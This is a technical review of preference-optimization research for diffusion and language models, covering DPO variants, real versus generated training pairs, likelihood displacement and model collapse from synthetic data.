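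DenseDPO also uses partly noised recordings. Wu, Kag and colleagues add different noise to two copies of the same real video and have the model denoise both. The two results share the same overall movement but differ in details, so a judge can compare two versions of a jump rather than a jump and a person standing still. A mixture of 25% recording and 75% noise was usually enough to preserve the movement.

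In DenseDPO, both videos in a pair take their structure from the same real recording. Such pairs vary less than independent samples, which makes training less effective. To compensate, annotators label segments of about a second instead of whole clips. With a third of the labelled data, DenseDPO greatly improved motion compared with ordinary DPO and matched it on visual quality, text alignment and consistency over time. A human or a vision-language model still decides which generated video is better, so real video can improve preference pairs without serving as the preferred side.

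### Damaging real footage on purpose

Generating rejected videos is slow. In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) report that one high-resolution CogVideoX video takes 550 seconds to generate on a top-end graphics processor. They avoid this step by using a real clip as the chosen side and an edited copy of it as the rejected side. The copy is played backwards, has some frames shuffled, or has blur, noise or shifted colours. They also add an SFT term on the real clip to the DPO loss.

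Thirty participants rated videos from 1 to 5. The average score across visual quality, motion and match to the prompt was 3.12 for the base model, 3.27 after SFT and 3.82 after the new method. Motion improved most, from 2.32 for the base model to 2.92 after SFT and 3.93 after the new method. These results support training on bad examples alongside real footage. They don't show whether edited footage makes better bad examples than the model's own failures, because the study included no DPO run on generated pairs.

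There is reason to doubt that training against edited clips helps. Generators rarely play a walk backwards, for example, and making a rare fault rarer changes little. Cheng, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imperfectly mimic generators' faults. The edits may also be too easy to spot. Li, Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained on obvious differences soon becomes confident while learning only superficial distinctions. Edited clips could have this effect, although the ratings in Cheng, Dong and colleagues' experiment suggest that the model learned something useful about movement. Their paper's theorems extend standard results about DPO to video but do not address how closely the edits must resemble real failures.

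### Photographs and repainted copies

Image researchers first extended the self-play idea with SPIN-Diffusion, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). The method needs only a set of good images and treats samples from earlier versions of the model as the rejected side. After three rounds, its average PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, was 22.00, compared with 21.45 for SFT. SPIN-Diffusion beat Diffusion-DPO on 62.4% of prompts by PickScore and on 55.8% by ImageReward, a similar scorer. As with SPIN for text, an ideal run would stop once the model matched its target images, which can be photographs or generated pictures.

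Diffusion-DRO removes the separate rounds. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, derive a loss from inverse reinforcement learning that, for one noise level, is

$$\|\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(\bar x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t)\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the model in training and $\theta$ is a recent copy of it. The first term is the SFT loss on a noisy example image $\bar x_t$. The second term rewards the model for making a different prediction from the copy on $x_t$, an image the copy is partway through generating. The second term can lower the loss without limit, so the method stops training on a pair once the margin between the example and the sample reaches a threshold.

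The copy periodically takes on the model's new weights. The two predictions are then equal, so the second term and its gradient are zero, and the first update is pure SFT. After that, the second term pushes the model further in whatever direction it has begun to move, so the generated samples amplify what the model learns from the examples rather than identify particular mistakes. Wu, Ruan and colleagues report winning more than 70% of comparisons scored by PickScore. They also suggest choosing the example images by ranking samples on people's preferences, so "expert" images need not be photographs either.

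*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealAlign, which combines this loss with DPO and does start from photographs. The group is different from the SPIN team, which has the same leading surnames. They began with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3, a public preference dataset, and kept the 10,475 that were more colourful than average. A program found the part of each photograph that draws the eye, and an old image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, repainted that part to match the caption. Because this model produces rather poor images, the copy usually has a local fault on an otherwise identical background.

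The researchers then kept only the 4,041 pairs in which the photograph's PickScore was at least 0.02 higher than the copy's. From these, they used the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores. The first stage used Diffusion-DRO to train the model towards the photographs. The second stage applied Diffusion-DPO to the photographs and repainted copies, starting from the first-stage model and also using it as the reference.

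For Stable Diffusion 1.5, RealAlign scored higher on all six automatic measures than a Diffusion-DPO model trained on 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images. The difference on PickScore was only 21.04 against 21.03. For the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RealAlign led on five of the six measures and trailed on UnifiedReward by 0.01.

In the same experiment, Diffusion-DPO lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's score on DeQA, a measure of perceptual image quality, from 4.09 to 3.96, while RealAlign raised it to 4.26. Pick-a-Pic's images come from older generators, so even the chosen ones may be worse than what Stable Diffusion 3.5 already produces. Critics of generated pairs describe this kind of inherited fault, although here the model inherited it from other generators rather than from itself.

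Removing one stage at a time shows which stage is responsible for the effect. The table covers Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 is another estimate of human preference.

| Stages used | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Repainted pairs only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Moving towards photographs only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Both | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |

Without the first stage, the pairs added little to the preference scores, but they produced almost all of the gain in DeQA. Chen and colleagues suggest that photographs are too different from the model's initial output for paired comparisons to help much on their own. RDPO's results with different numbers of steps fit that explanation.

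Repainting brought no consistent benefit here, even though closely matched pairs should make it harder for the model to learn irrelevant differences. Replacing the repainted copies with entirely new images, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions, gave a PickScore of 21.05 and a DeQA score of 4.00, while HPSv3 fell from 7.33 to 7.09.

Eighteen people also compared images from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 version for 60 prompts, with a majority vote deciding each prompt. They favoured RealAlign over both the original model and Diffusion-DPO. Chen and colleagues report that RealAlign won 11 of 15 prompts against the original in both anime and concept art, two of the four prompt categories. Against Diffusion-DPO, it won 9 of 15 in one and 10 of 15 in the other. Chance alone would produce at least 19 wins out of 30 about one time in ten, so RealAlign's lead over Diffusion-DPO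 in these categories could be chance. The results do suggest that training on photographs didn't make the model worse at these two styles.

### The same method with AI images

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment that bears directly on whether the chosen images need to be real. They repeated the two stages on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with generated images in place of photographs. One set came from Pick-a-Pic, and the other consisted of high-engagement pictures from Civitai, a site where people share AI images.

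| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| RealAlign, photographs without selection | 20.88 | 0.22 | 2.99 | 6.91 | 3.94 | 5.59 |
| RealAlign, 512 selected photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 3.06 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
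| RealAlign, Pick-a-Pic images | 21.26 | 0.67 | 3.13 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| RealAlign, Civitai images | 21.57 | 0.74 | 3.22 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

The Civitai images gave better results than the photographs on every measure. They raised PickScore by 0.92 over the untrained model, compared with 0.39 for the photographs. Even the Pick-a-Pic images gave better results than the photographs on everything except DeQA, where they left the model scoring slightly lower than before training.

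Attractive images better than the model's own improved these scores, and they didn't have to be photographs. This is consistent with the idea that a model needs outside examples, because people had selected Civitai's popular pictures from many attempts, and many were probably made with stronger models than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is an early model. A frontier model may have no better generator to learn from, and photographs might then have an advantage that this experiment can't reveal.

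Selection mattered for the photographs too. Without it, RealAlign fell below Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Picking the top 512 photographs by PickScore, with no other filter, brought RealAlign's PickScore to 21.05. Chen and colleagues write that their method "does not critically depend on highly curated data", which is fair as a comparison with the untrained model. But on those three measures, their claim to match 851,000 human-labelled pairs does depend on selection.

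### The training data behind the scores

Almost all of these figures come from models that estimate human preference, and the models' training data could bias the comparison. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward on ImageRewardDB, and HPSv3 on HPDv3. Chen and colleagues describe the comparisons in all three datasets as people's choices between two generated images. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the main generators include Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Dreamlike for Pick-a-Pic, and models from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1 for HPDv3.

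A scorer trained only on generated images can learn which of them people like, but it has no direct evidence of how photographs compare. For example, it won't learn to penalise unnaturally smooth skin if every training image has it. It may also rate photographs erratically because its training data included none. Either problem could make it favour the Civitai images over the photographs, regardless of which people would prefer.

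Chen and colleagues found signs of such a bias in models trained on these preferences. Methods that used pairwise choices tended to improve particular traits, such as smoothness, without consistently making images more realistic. FlowGRPO, which trains against a learned reward model, reached higher preference scores, but its images were more uniform in style. However, they measured realism as the difference between two PickScores, one for a prompt beginning "Realistic photo" and one for a prompt beginning "CG render", so the measure can detect only the kinds of realism that PickScore captures.

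HPSv3 may instead favor RealAlign, because HPDv3 also contains the professional photographs that RealAlign uses. If HPSv3's training rewarded images like these, it would tend to score a generator that imitates them highly. RealAlign's largest advantage is indeed on HPSv3. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, RealAlign raised the HPSv3 score by 2.74 points, while Diffusion-DPO raised it by 0.76. Their PickScore gains were 0.38 and 0.28. But Civitai images also beat the photographs on HPSv3, by 1.34 points, so any preference it has for photographs was not strong enough to reverse the result.

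PickScore raises a more immediate problem, because Chen and colleagues used it to discard pairs, rank the remaining photographs and evaluate the trained model. The test prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also came from Pick-a-Pic. Training on photographs chosen for their high PickScore and then measuring improvement with PickScore is partly circular. The filter removed 61% of the pairs, but this result is hard to interpret because the filter can't distinguish a copy that barely changed from one whose damage PickScore missed.

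Selecting the top 512 photographs by PickScore also raised ImageReward, from 0.22 to 0.32, so the benefit was not confined to PickScore. But ImageReward was trained on similar comparisons and may score images similarly. DeQA, which rates perceptual quality instead of preference, rose from 3.70 to 3.94 with unselected photographs and only to 3.96 with selected ones. The gain from unselected photographs is the paper's best evidence that photographs helped in a way that PickScore's choices can't explain.

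### Separating real data from everything else

A fair test would change only the source of the chosen images. Most of the comparisons change several things at once.

| Comparison | What differs besides real data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RealDPO and SFT | The loss and the use of rejected videos; both can use the same recordings | RealDPO ahead with viewers |
| RealDPO and VideoAlign | The training videos, and a reward model's labels in VideoAlign | RealDPO ahead with viewers |
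| RDPO pairs alone and human-labelled pairs | The number of pairs and who labelled them | No difference on Physics-IQ |
| RealAlign and Diffusion-DPO | An extra training stage, the selection of images and the generators behind the pairs | RealAlign slightly ahead |
| RealAlign with photographs and with Civitai images | How people selected the images, and the subjects they show | Civitai images ahead on automatic scores |

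The comparisons with SFT test whether contrast helps once real data is available, and the video results suggest that it does. These comparisons can't show whether real data helps, because both methods train on it. RealDPO's comparison with VideoAlign comes closer to testing that, but VideoAlign's low score could be due to a poor reward model just as easily as to poor videos.

RealAlign needs few photographs and no human labels, but it still involves a great deal of training, part of it on the model's own fresh samples. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its first stage runs for 1,600 steps of 256 images each, so the model sees each of the 512 photographs about 800 times, each time with a newly generated partial image. The second stage goes through the pairs about 500 times. None of RealAlign's tests includes plain SFT on the same 512 photographs for the same number of steps, which would show how much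 of the first stage's benefit came from Diffusion-DRO.

Changing the loss alone can matter a good deal. Li, Wu and colleagues added one term to Diffusion-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Poly}} = -\log p + \alpha\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the implied chance that the chosen image is better, and a positive $\alpha$ suits datasets with inconsistent labels. Trained on the same Pick-a-Pic data, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 6.87 points higher with the new loss than with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects. So when a method that uses both photographs and a new loss beats Diffusion-DPO, the photographs may account for only part of the improvement.

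Better generated pairs can also help. Li, Wu and colleagues built a dataset of a million image pairs with recent generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, and used several vision-language models to filter and label them. They report far better results than with older public datasets. On this data, ordinary Diffusion-DPO worked best and the extra term was unnecessary. They blame the older datasets' failings on outdated generators, low resolution and contradictory labels, such as a winner that looks attractive but ignores part of the prompt. Replacing the old pairs with either photographs or newer generated images fixes the first two problems.

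People could narrow the question by directly comparing the outputs of RealAlign's three versions, without using PickScore or related scoring models. The versions were trained on photographs, Pick-a-Pic images and Civitai images, but share a starting model and a training method. A stricter test would add a fourth version trained on the best of many samples from Stable Diffusion 1.5, chosen with the same care as the photographs. That would address the critics' original claim about what a model can learn from its own output.

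## Why do pairs sampled from the model itself often train it better?

When both answers in a pair come from the model itself, the rejected one is a mistake the model makes now, so making it less probable changes the model's behaviour directly. The model can already produce the chosen answer, so training only has to make it more common. A reward model trained on such pairs also learns from the kind of text it will later have to score, which may be why West-of-N's reward models kept improving on the language model's own samples.

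The improvement can be large. Chen, Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write five answers to each prompt, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pick the best one through successive comparisons. DPO on the resulting pairs, which contained only the smaller model's own answers, raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 47.6% to 73.1%, with Mixtral, another open model, as the judge.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

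DPO widens the gap between two answers, and its loss has no term for any other answer. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia. The model answers "Yes" 80% of the time, and "No" and "Never" 10% of the time each. Suppose also that it represents each word by two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how casual it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1).

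A DPO update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's numbers minus the rejected word's. For "No" over "Never", that direction is (−1, 1), or less negative and more casual. "Yes" lies further in this direction than "No" does. For "No" over "Yes", the direction is (2, 0), or more negative. The table shows the probabilities after each pair has lowered the loss by the same amount, with $\beta = 1$.

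| Training pair | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| "No" over "Never" | 4% | 2% | 94% | 0.313 |
| "No" over "Yes" | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.313 |

Training on the first pair makes the model more dangerous, even though the label is reasonable and the loss falls. This is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable during training and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. The second pair contains the mistake the model usually makes. Suppressing that mistake frees a lot of probability, and both safe answers become more likely.

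A pair with an improbable chosen answer can also lose most of its influence on training while that answer is still improbable. The weight DPO gives a pair depends on how much the answers' probabilities have changed since training began, regardless of their starting values. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer with probability $10^{-20}$, and $\beta = 0.1$. If training multiplies this probability by $10^{13}$ and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05, although the model would still give that kind of answer only once in ten million attempts.

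*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on factual errors in models that interpret images, makes the stronger claim that the gradient vanishes for such answers because a reference probability near zero makes the implied reward infinite. But the trained model starts with the same tiny probability, so the ratio is one and the pair begins with its full weight.

### Displacement in real models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that displacement can occur even when the chosen answer is already likely. They trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and forms of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it went mostly to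 harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

Their analysis links displacement to similarity between the two answers inside the model. For longer answers, they add up the internal vectors that the model produces at each word, giving $H_w$ for the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and compute

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The first term measures how much the two vectors point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's vector. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

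The most serious failure came from on-policy pairs. Razin and colleagues wanted to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, so they sampled two answers per request and marked refusals as better. The model already refused most requests, and over 70% of the pairs were two refusals. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

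This failure did not occur when the model was trained on human-labelled answers from a variety of models, or on the 5% of its own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. On-policy sampling therefore doesn't prevent displacement by itself. The two answers also have to differ in the respect that matters, and a model that usually behaves well produces few such pairs.

Displacement also occurs on examples the model wasn't trained on. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected answers in a test set became much less probable after DPO.

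### Online and offline training compared

Online training samples new answers from the current model throughout, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared them using the same loss, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers in a pair. Both versions started from the same preference data. The offline version trained on those pairs directly. The online version used them to fit a preference model, which then labelled pairs of fresh samples, so it had no additional human judgments.

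The researchers ran the comparison on four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. At the same distance from the SFT model, online training generally gave better results, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline results came from a search over training settings and the online results from one fixed set, so better tuning doesn't explain the lead. Online training did use more computation, and the researchers didn't try to equalise this. Both methods eventually got worse as training moved the models further from the SFT model.

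Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the wider variety of online samples nor the poor quality of some offline answers convincingly accounted for it. Offline training improved when its data came from a model close to the starting one, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training. They also found that offline models were better than online models at telling which answer in a pair people preferred, but wrote worse answers. This can happen as it does in the bleach example, where a model trained on "No" over "Never" ranks that pair correctly but usually says "Yes".

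*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) centers on coverage, which matters for the penalty that keeps a model near its reference. Reinforcement learning estimates this penalty from fresh samples, so a rise in "Yes" to 94% would affect the estimate. Offline DPO calculates probability ratios only for the answers in its dataset. If "Yes" isn't among them, the loss doesn't reflect the change.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues examined when fresh samples from the model justify the extra computation. Their experiments ranged from toy problems to language models trained on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Fresh sampling helped most when the reference model rarely gave high-reward answers. Lowering the probability of bad answers, as DPO and reinforcement learning both do, provided a separate benefit. When good answers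 were already likely, supervised training on a fixed dataset could be enough.

The paper attributes the difference to how quickly each method concentrates probability. Supervised training pushes up the probability of all the good answers in its data together. The other methods can quickly shift probability to a few of them, so the next batch of samples contains more of those answers.

These experiments date from 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Tang and colleagues found that the gap persisted in larger models, but they did not test the most advanced models of the time.

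### Does the chosen answer have to be good?

A year later, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the effect of the chosen answer's quality from that of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT. For each prompt, a reward model sorted five answers, most of them from other models, into tiers from best to worst. On UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the best answer with different rejected ones gave length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates between 33.6% and 36.5%. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

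They then varied one factor at a time. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

The Delta Learning Hypothesis puts more weight on the gap. It holds that a pair can improve a model even when both answers are weaker than the model's own, because the difference between them indicates a direction for improvement. Pan and colleagues' theory shows how this could work, although they themselves call it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. If chosen answers come independently from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones from $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

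$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. The chosen answers come from a source that is right 60% of the time, and the rejected ones from a source that is right 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would ideally produce a model that is right 90% of the time. SFT on the chosen answers would lower the model's accuracy to 60%. So would DPO if the rejected answers were random samples from the model itself, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_w$. Answers from a weaker source can therefore improve a stronger model, but only if the rejected answers come from a source that is weaker still.

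The Olmo 3 reasoning model fits this pattern, since imitating certain answers made it worse, but the same answers later helped when used as the chosen side of pairs. Pan and colleagues' results also give some support. Training a model to prefer low-tier answers over the worst ones raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, about half the gain from using the best answers. The tiers rank answers only against each other, so it isn't clear that both of these tiers were weaker than the model's own answers. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, the same design lowered the score for following explicit instructions from 74.3 to 66.5.

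The formula would also amplify any other difference between the two sources, such as length or tone. This may be one reason pairing a large model's answers with a small model's has given uneven results.

Pan and colleagues also tested the design behind SPIN, which pairs fixed chosen answers with fresh rejected answers from the current model. They show that for small $\beta$ this is nearly the same as SFT plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback prompts, the design reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen answers. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. A typical sample from the model thus adds little as a rejected answer, and developers may gain more by selecting samples that contain a real mistake.

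### Which samples to pair

Xiao and colleagues found that the usual pairing of best and worst samples often worked worse with more samples per prompt, although they had expected it to work better. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, they defined each answer's position as the number of standard deviations between its score and the average for that prompt. They built 21 datasets from different combinations of positions and trained four models on each. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 samples per prompt and the highest-scoring sample as the chosen answer.

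| Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score of all | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

The problem comes from using the worst answer as the rejected one, since the best of 400 works well when paired with other answers. The paper recommends using a rejected answer two standard deviations below average, but for this model an average answer works almost as well. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the model learns mostly from the chosen answer, once the two answers differ enough.

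Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the growing gap in scores, arguing that the DPO loss saturates when the gap is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of five samples differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 400 by about 6. However, the loss uses the trained model's probabilities, not the reward model's scores, so a large gap in scores can't saturate it directly. A likelier reason is that the worst of 400 answers is a rare, abnormal failure. The model can quickly learn to recognise it, which would explain why these pairs gave the lowest training loss, but making it even rarer barely affects ordinary answers.

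Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. Three of the four models improved steadily up to 200 samples, and the fourth slipped slightly at the end. The extra sampling takes a lot of compute for what it adds. An earlier team's DPO run on the same Llama model reached 48.2% with five samples, less than a point below the 49.1% that Xiao and colleagues report with 400.

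A reward score also can't show whether two poor answers have the same fault. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) compares one chosen answer with several rejected ones. It groups the samples by meaning and rejects the lowest-scoring answer in each group. If the eight lowest-scoring answers to a medical question all break off mid-sentence, rejecting only those eight would miss a common answer that is well written but gives the wrong dose.

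A more elaborate version looks for the set $S$ of rejected answers that minimises

$$\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\,\min_{j \in S} d_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is an answer's score, $\bar r$ the average score and $d_{ij}$ the distance in meaning between two answers. Low-scoring answers count for more, so the method places a rejected answer near each large cluster of them. It assumes that making one answer less probable also suppresses its neighbours. The refusal experiment shows the risk in this, because the chosen answer can be one of those neighbours.

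### When good answers are rare

Much of this evidence is compatible with the case for real data. It shows that a model learns efficiently from its own samples when they include good answers, while critics of model-sampled pairs mainly worry about answers that never appear in the samples.

Fresh sampling can still make rare answers much more common. Suppose each round trains the model to imitate the best of four samples, and the judge always picks the rare answer when it appears. An answer that starts at 1% then reaches about 47% in three rounds. One that starts at one in a million needs ten rounds to reach that level, and the model would have to produce it first. A human-written example can supply such an answer immediately.

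The two positions conflict over whether text the model assigns low probability makes a good chosen answer. The Index SLM team found that human-written refusals did damage, and Tang and colleagues got better offline results from data close to the starting model. But Pan and colleagues nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate in their experiments using only fixed pairs, written mostly by other models. Outside answers can evidently teach a model a lot if they are good enough and the model can learn to imitate them.

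A warm-up stage of SFT on outside examples can make preference pairs easier to learn from, because the model's own samples then include more answers of the desired kind. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes an agent that carries out research tasks, uses this order. The developers first fine-tuned the model, then had it attempt each task several times and paired its two best attempts with its two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. RealAlign's repainted photographs likewise helped more after a first stage had moved the model towards photographs.

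Developers can also start with off-policy pairs and finish with on-policy ones. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers rarely use the reverse order, perhaps because training would then end on the mismatched data that on-policy sampling is meant to avoid.

Mixing the two kinds of data in one stage can also work. Pan and colleagues kept strong outside answers as the chosen ones and added rejected answers from the model they were training. Making this on-policy data 10% of the total raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave no further gain. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about two points. The model's rejected answers helped mainly when paired with strong chosen answers. With weak ones, the same 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

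An SFT term in the DPO loss addresses displacement directly by rewarding the model for keeping the chosen answer probable. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, such a term prevented the fall in refusals, but removing overly similar pairs raised refusals further. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that a strict version could hold back learning. DPOP, which penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability, reached a win rate of 54.2% on the data that gave ordinary DPO 73.1%. They propose a penalty with an allowance $\delta$:

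$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \delta\right)\right]$$

With $\delta = 2$, the chosen answer can fall to 14% of its original probability before the penalty applies. This version scored 74.4% on AlpacaEval, slightly above ordinary DPO, and 79.3% on Arena-Hard, slightly below DPO's 80.5%. Some displacement may be harmless when the chosen answer is only the best of five samples, because the probability can go to better answers that nobody sampled. The same fall is counterproductive when the chosen answer is human text that the model is supposed to learn.

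Finally, the model can rewrite an outside answer in its own words. *P²-DPO* counts any answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a non-trivial probability, so a rewritten human answer could qualify. But when rewriting a proof, the model may replace an unfamiliar step with a familiar wrong one, so someone has to check that the new version kept what made the original worth learning.

Developers can instead improve the model's own answer, an approach that Pan and colleagues cite as effective. The improved version becomes the chosen answer and stays close to what the model would write, and the original can serve as the rejected one. Similar wording is not a problem in itself, since the number of edits did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests. Pairs that the model represents almost identically are riskier, and developers can use the CHES score to find them before training.

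## How much real data or human checking does the process need?

Real examples and human judgments cost far more than a model's own samples, so developers want to know how few they can use. No single percentage applies to every case. One proof shows that a model's error stays bounded even when nearly all of the training set is synthetic, while another shows harm from a synthetic share of 1%. The results differ because the proofs define success differently and assume different kinds of error in the synthetic data. The studies of mixtures and verifiers below all concern pretraining, SFT or similar training in which a model imitates examples, and none of them trained a model on preference pairs.

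### Keeping real data in every round

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop in which the model trains each round on the same real dataset plus new samples from its current version. Let $\lambda$ be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. They prove that the loop is stable if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

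Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the best model that this type of network can represent. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from that best model, and $L$ measures how much this sharpness varies between examples. Stability means that a model that starts close enough to the best one moves back towards it.

If the network can represent the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\lambda$ must be below one half, so synthetic examples can make up almost a third of the mixture. If $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ is 0.5, the limit on the synthetic share falls to a quarter. The same real examples can be reused in every round. However, retraining only returns the model to the point it would have reached with unlimited real data, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement over training on real data.

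The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the experiments show. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, a strong diffusion model stayed stable at every ratio up to one synthetic image per real one. On a dataset of faces, the same kind of model was stable only with fewer than about one synthetic image for every two real ones. Every model trained only on its own samples deteriorated. Ferbach and colleagues later extended the guarantee to any share of synthetic data, provided the best model is close enough to the real data.

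### Replacing old data or adding to it

Bertrand and colleagues discard the previous round's samples. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares that kind of replacement with keeping everything, using linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. In each round the latest model labels $T$ examples, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds the error is

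$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When the noise from round $i$ enters, that round's data is $1/i$ of the total, so the noise is weighted by $1/i^2$ in the squared error. The sum of these weights never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error under replacement is 100 times as large as it was after the first round, while under accumulation it is only 1.63 times as large, even though real data is by then just 1% of the collection.

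The size of the dataset explains only part of the benefit. If developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each round, the terms shrink only as $1/i$, so after 100 rounds the error is about 5.2 times its first value and still growing.

The researchers also pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models got worse at predicting the original stories under replacement, but stayed level or improved under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not the value of human writing. In a test with generated faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

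An error that stays bounded can still be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating large amounts of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

### How 1% can be too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, also from linear regression. They mix real examples with synthetic ones whose labels follow a slightly wrong rule. For large datasets, the error is approximately

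$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $p$ is the share that is synthetic, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's labels and the right rule's labels. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

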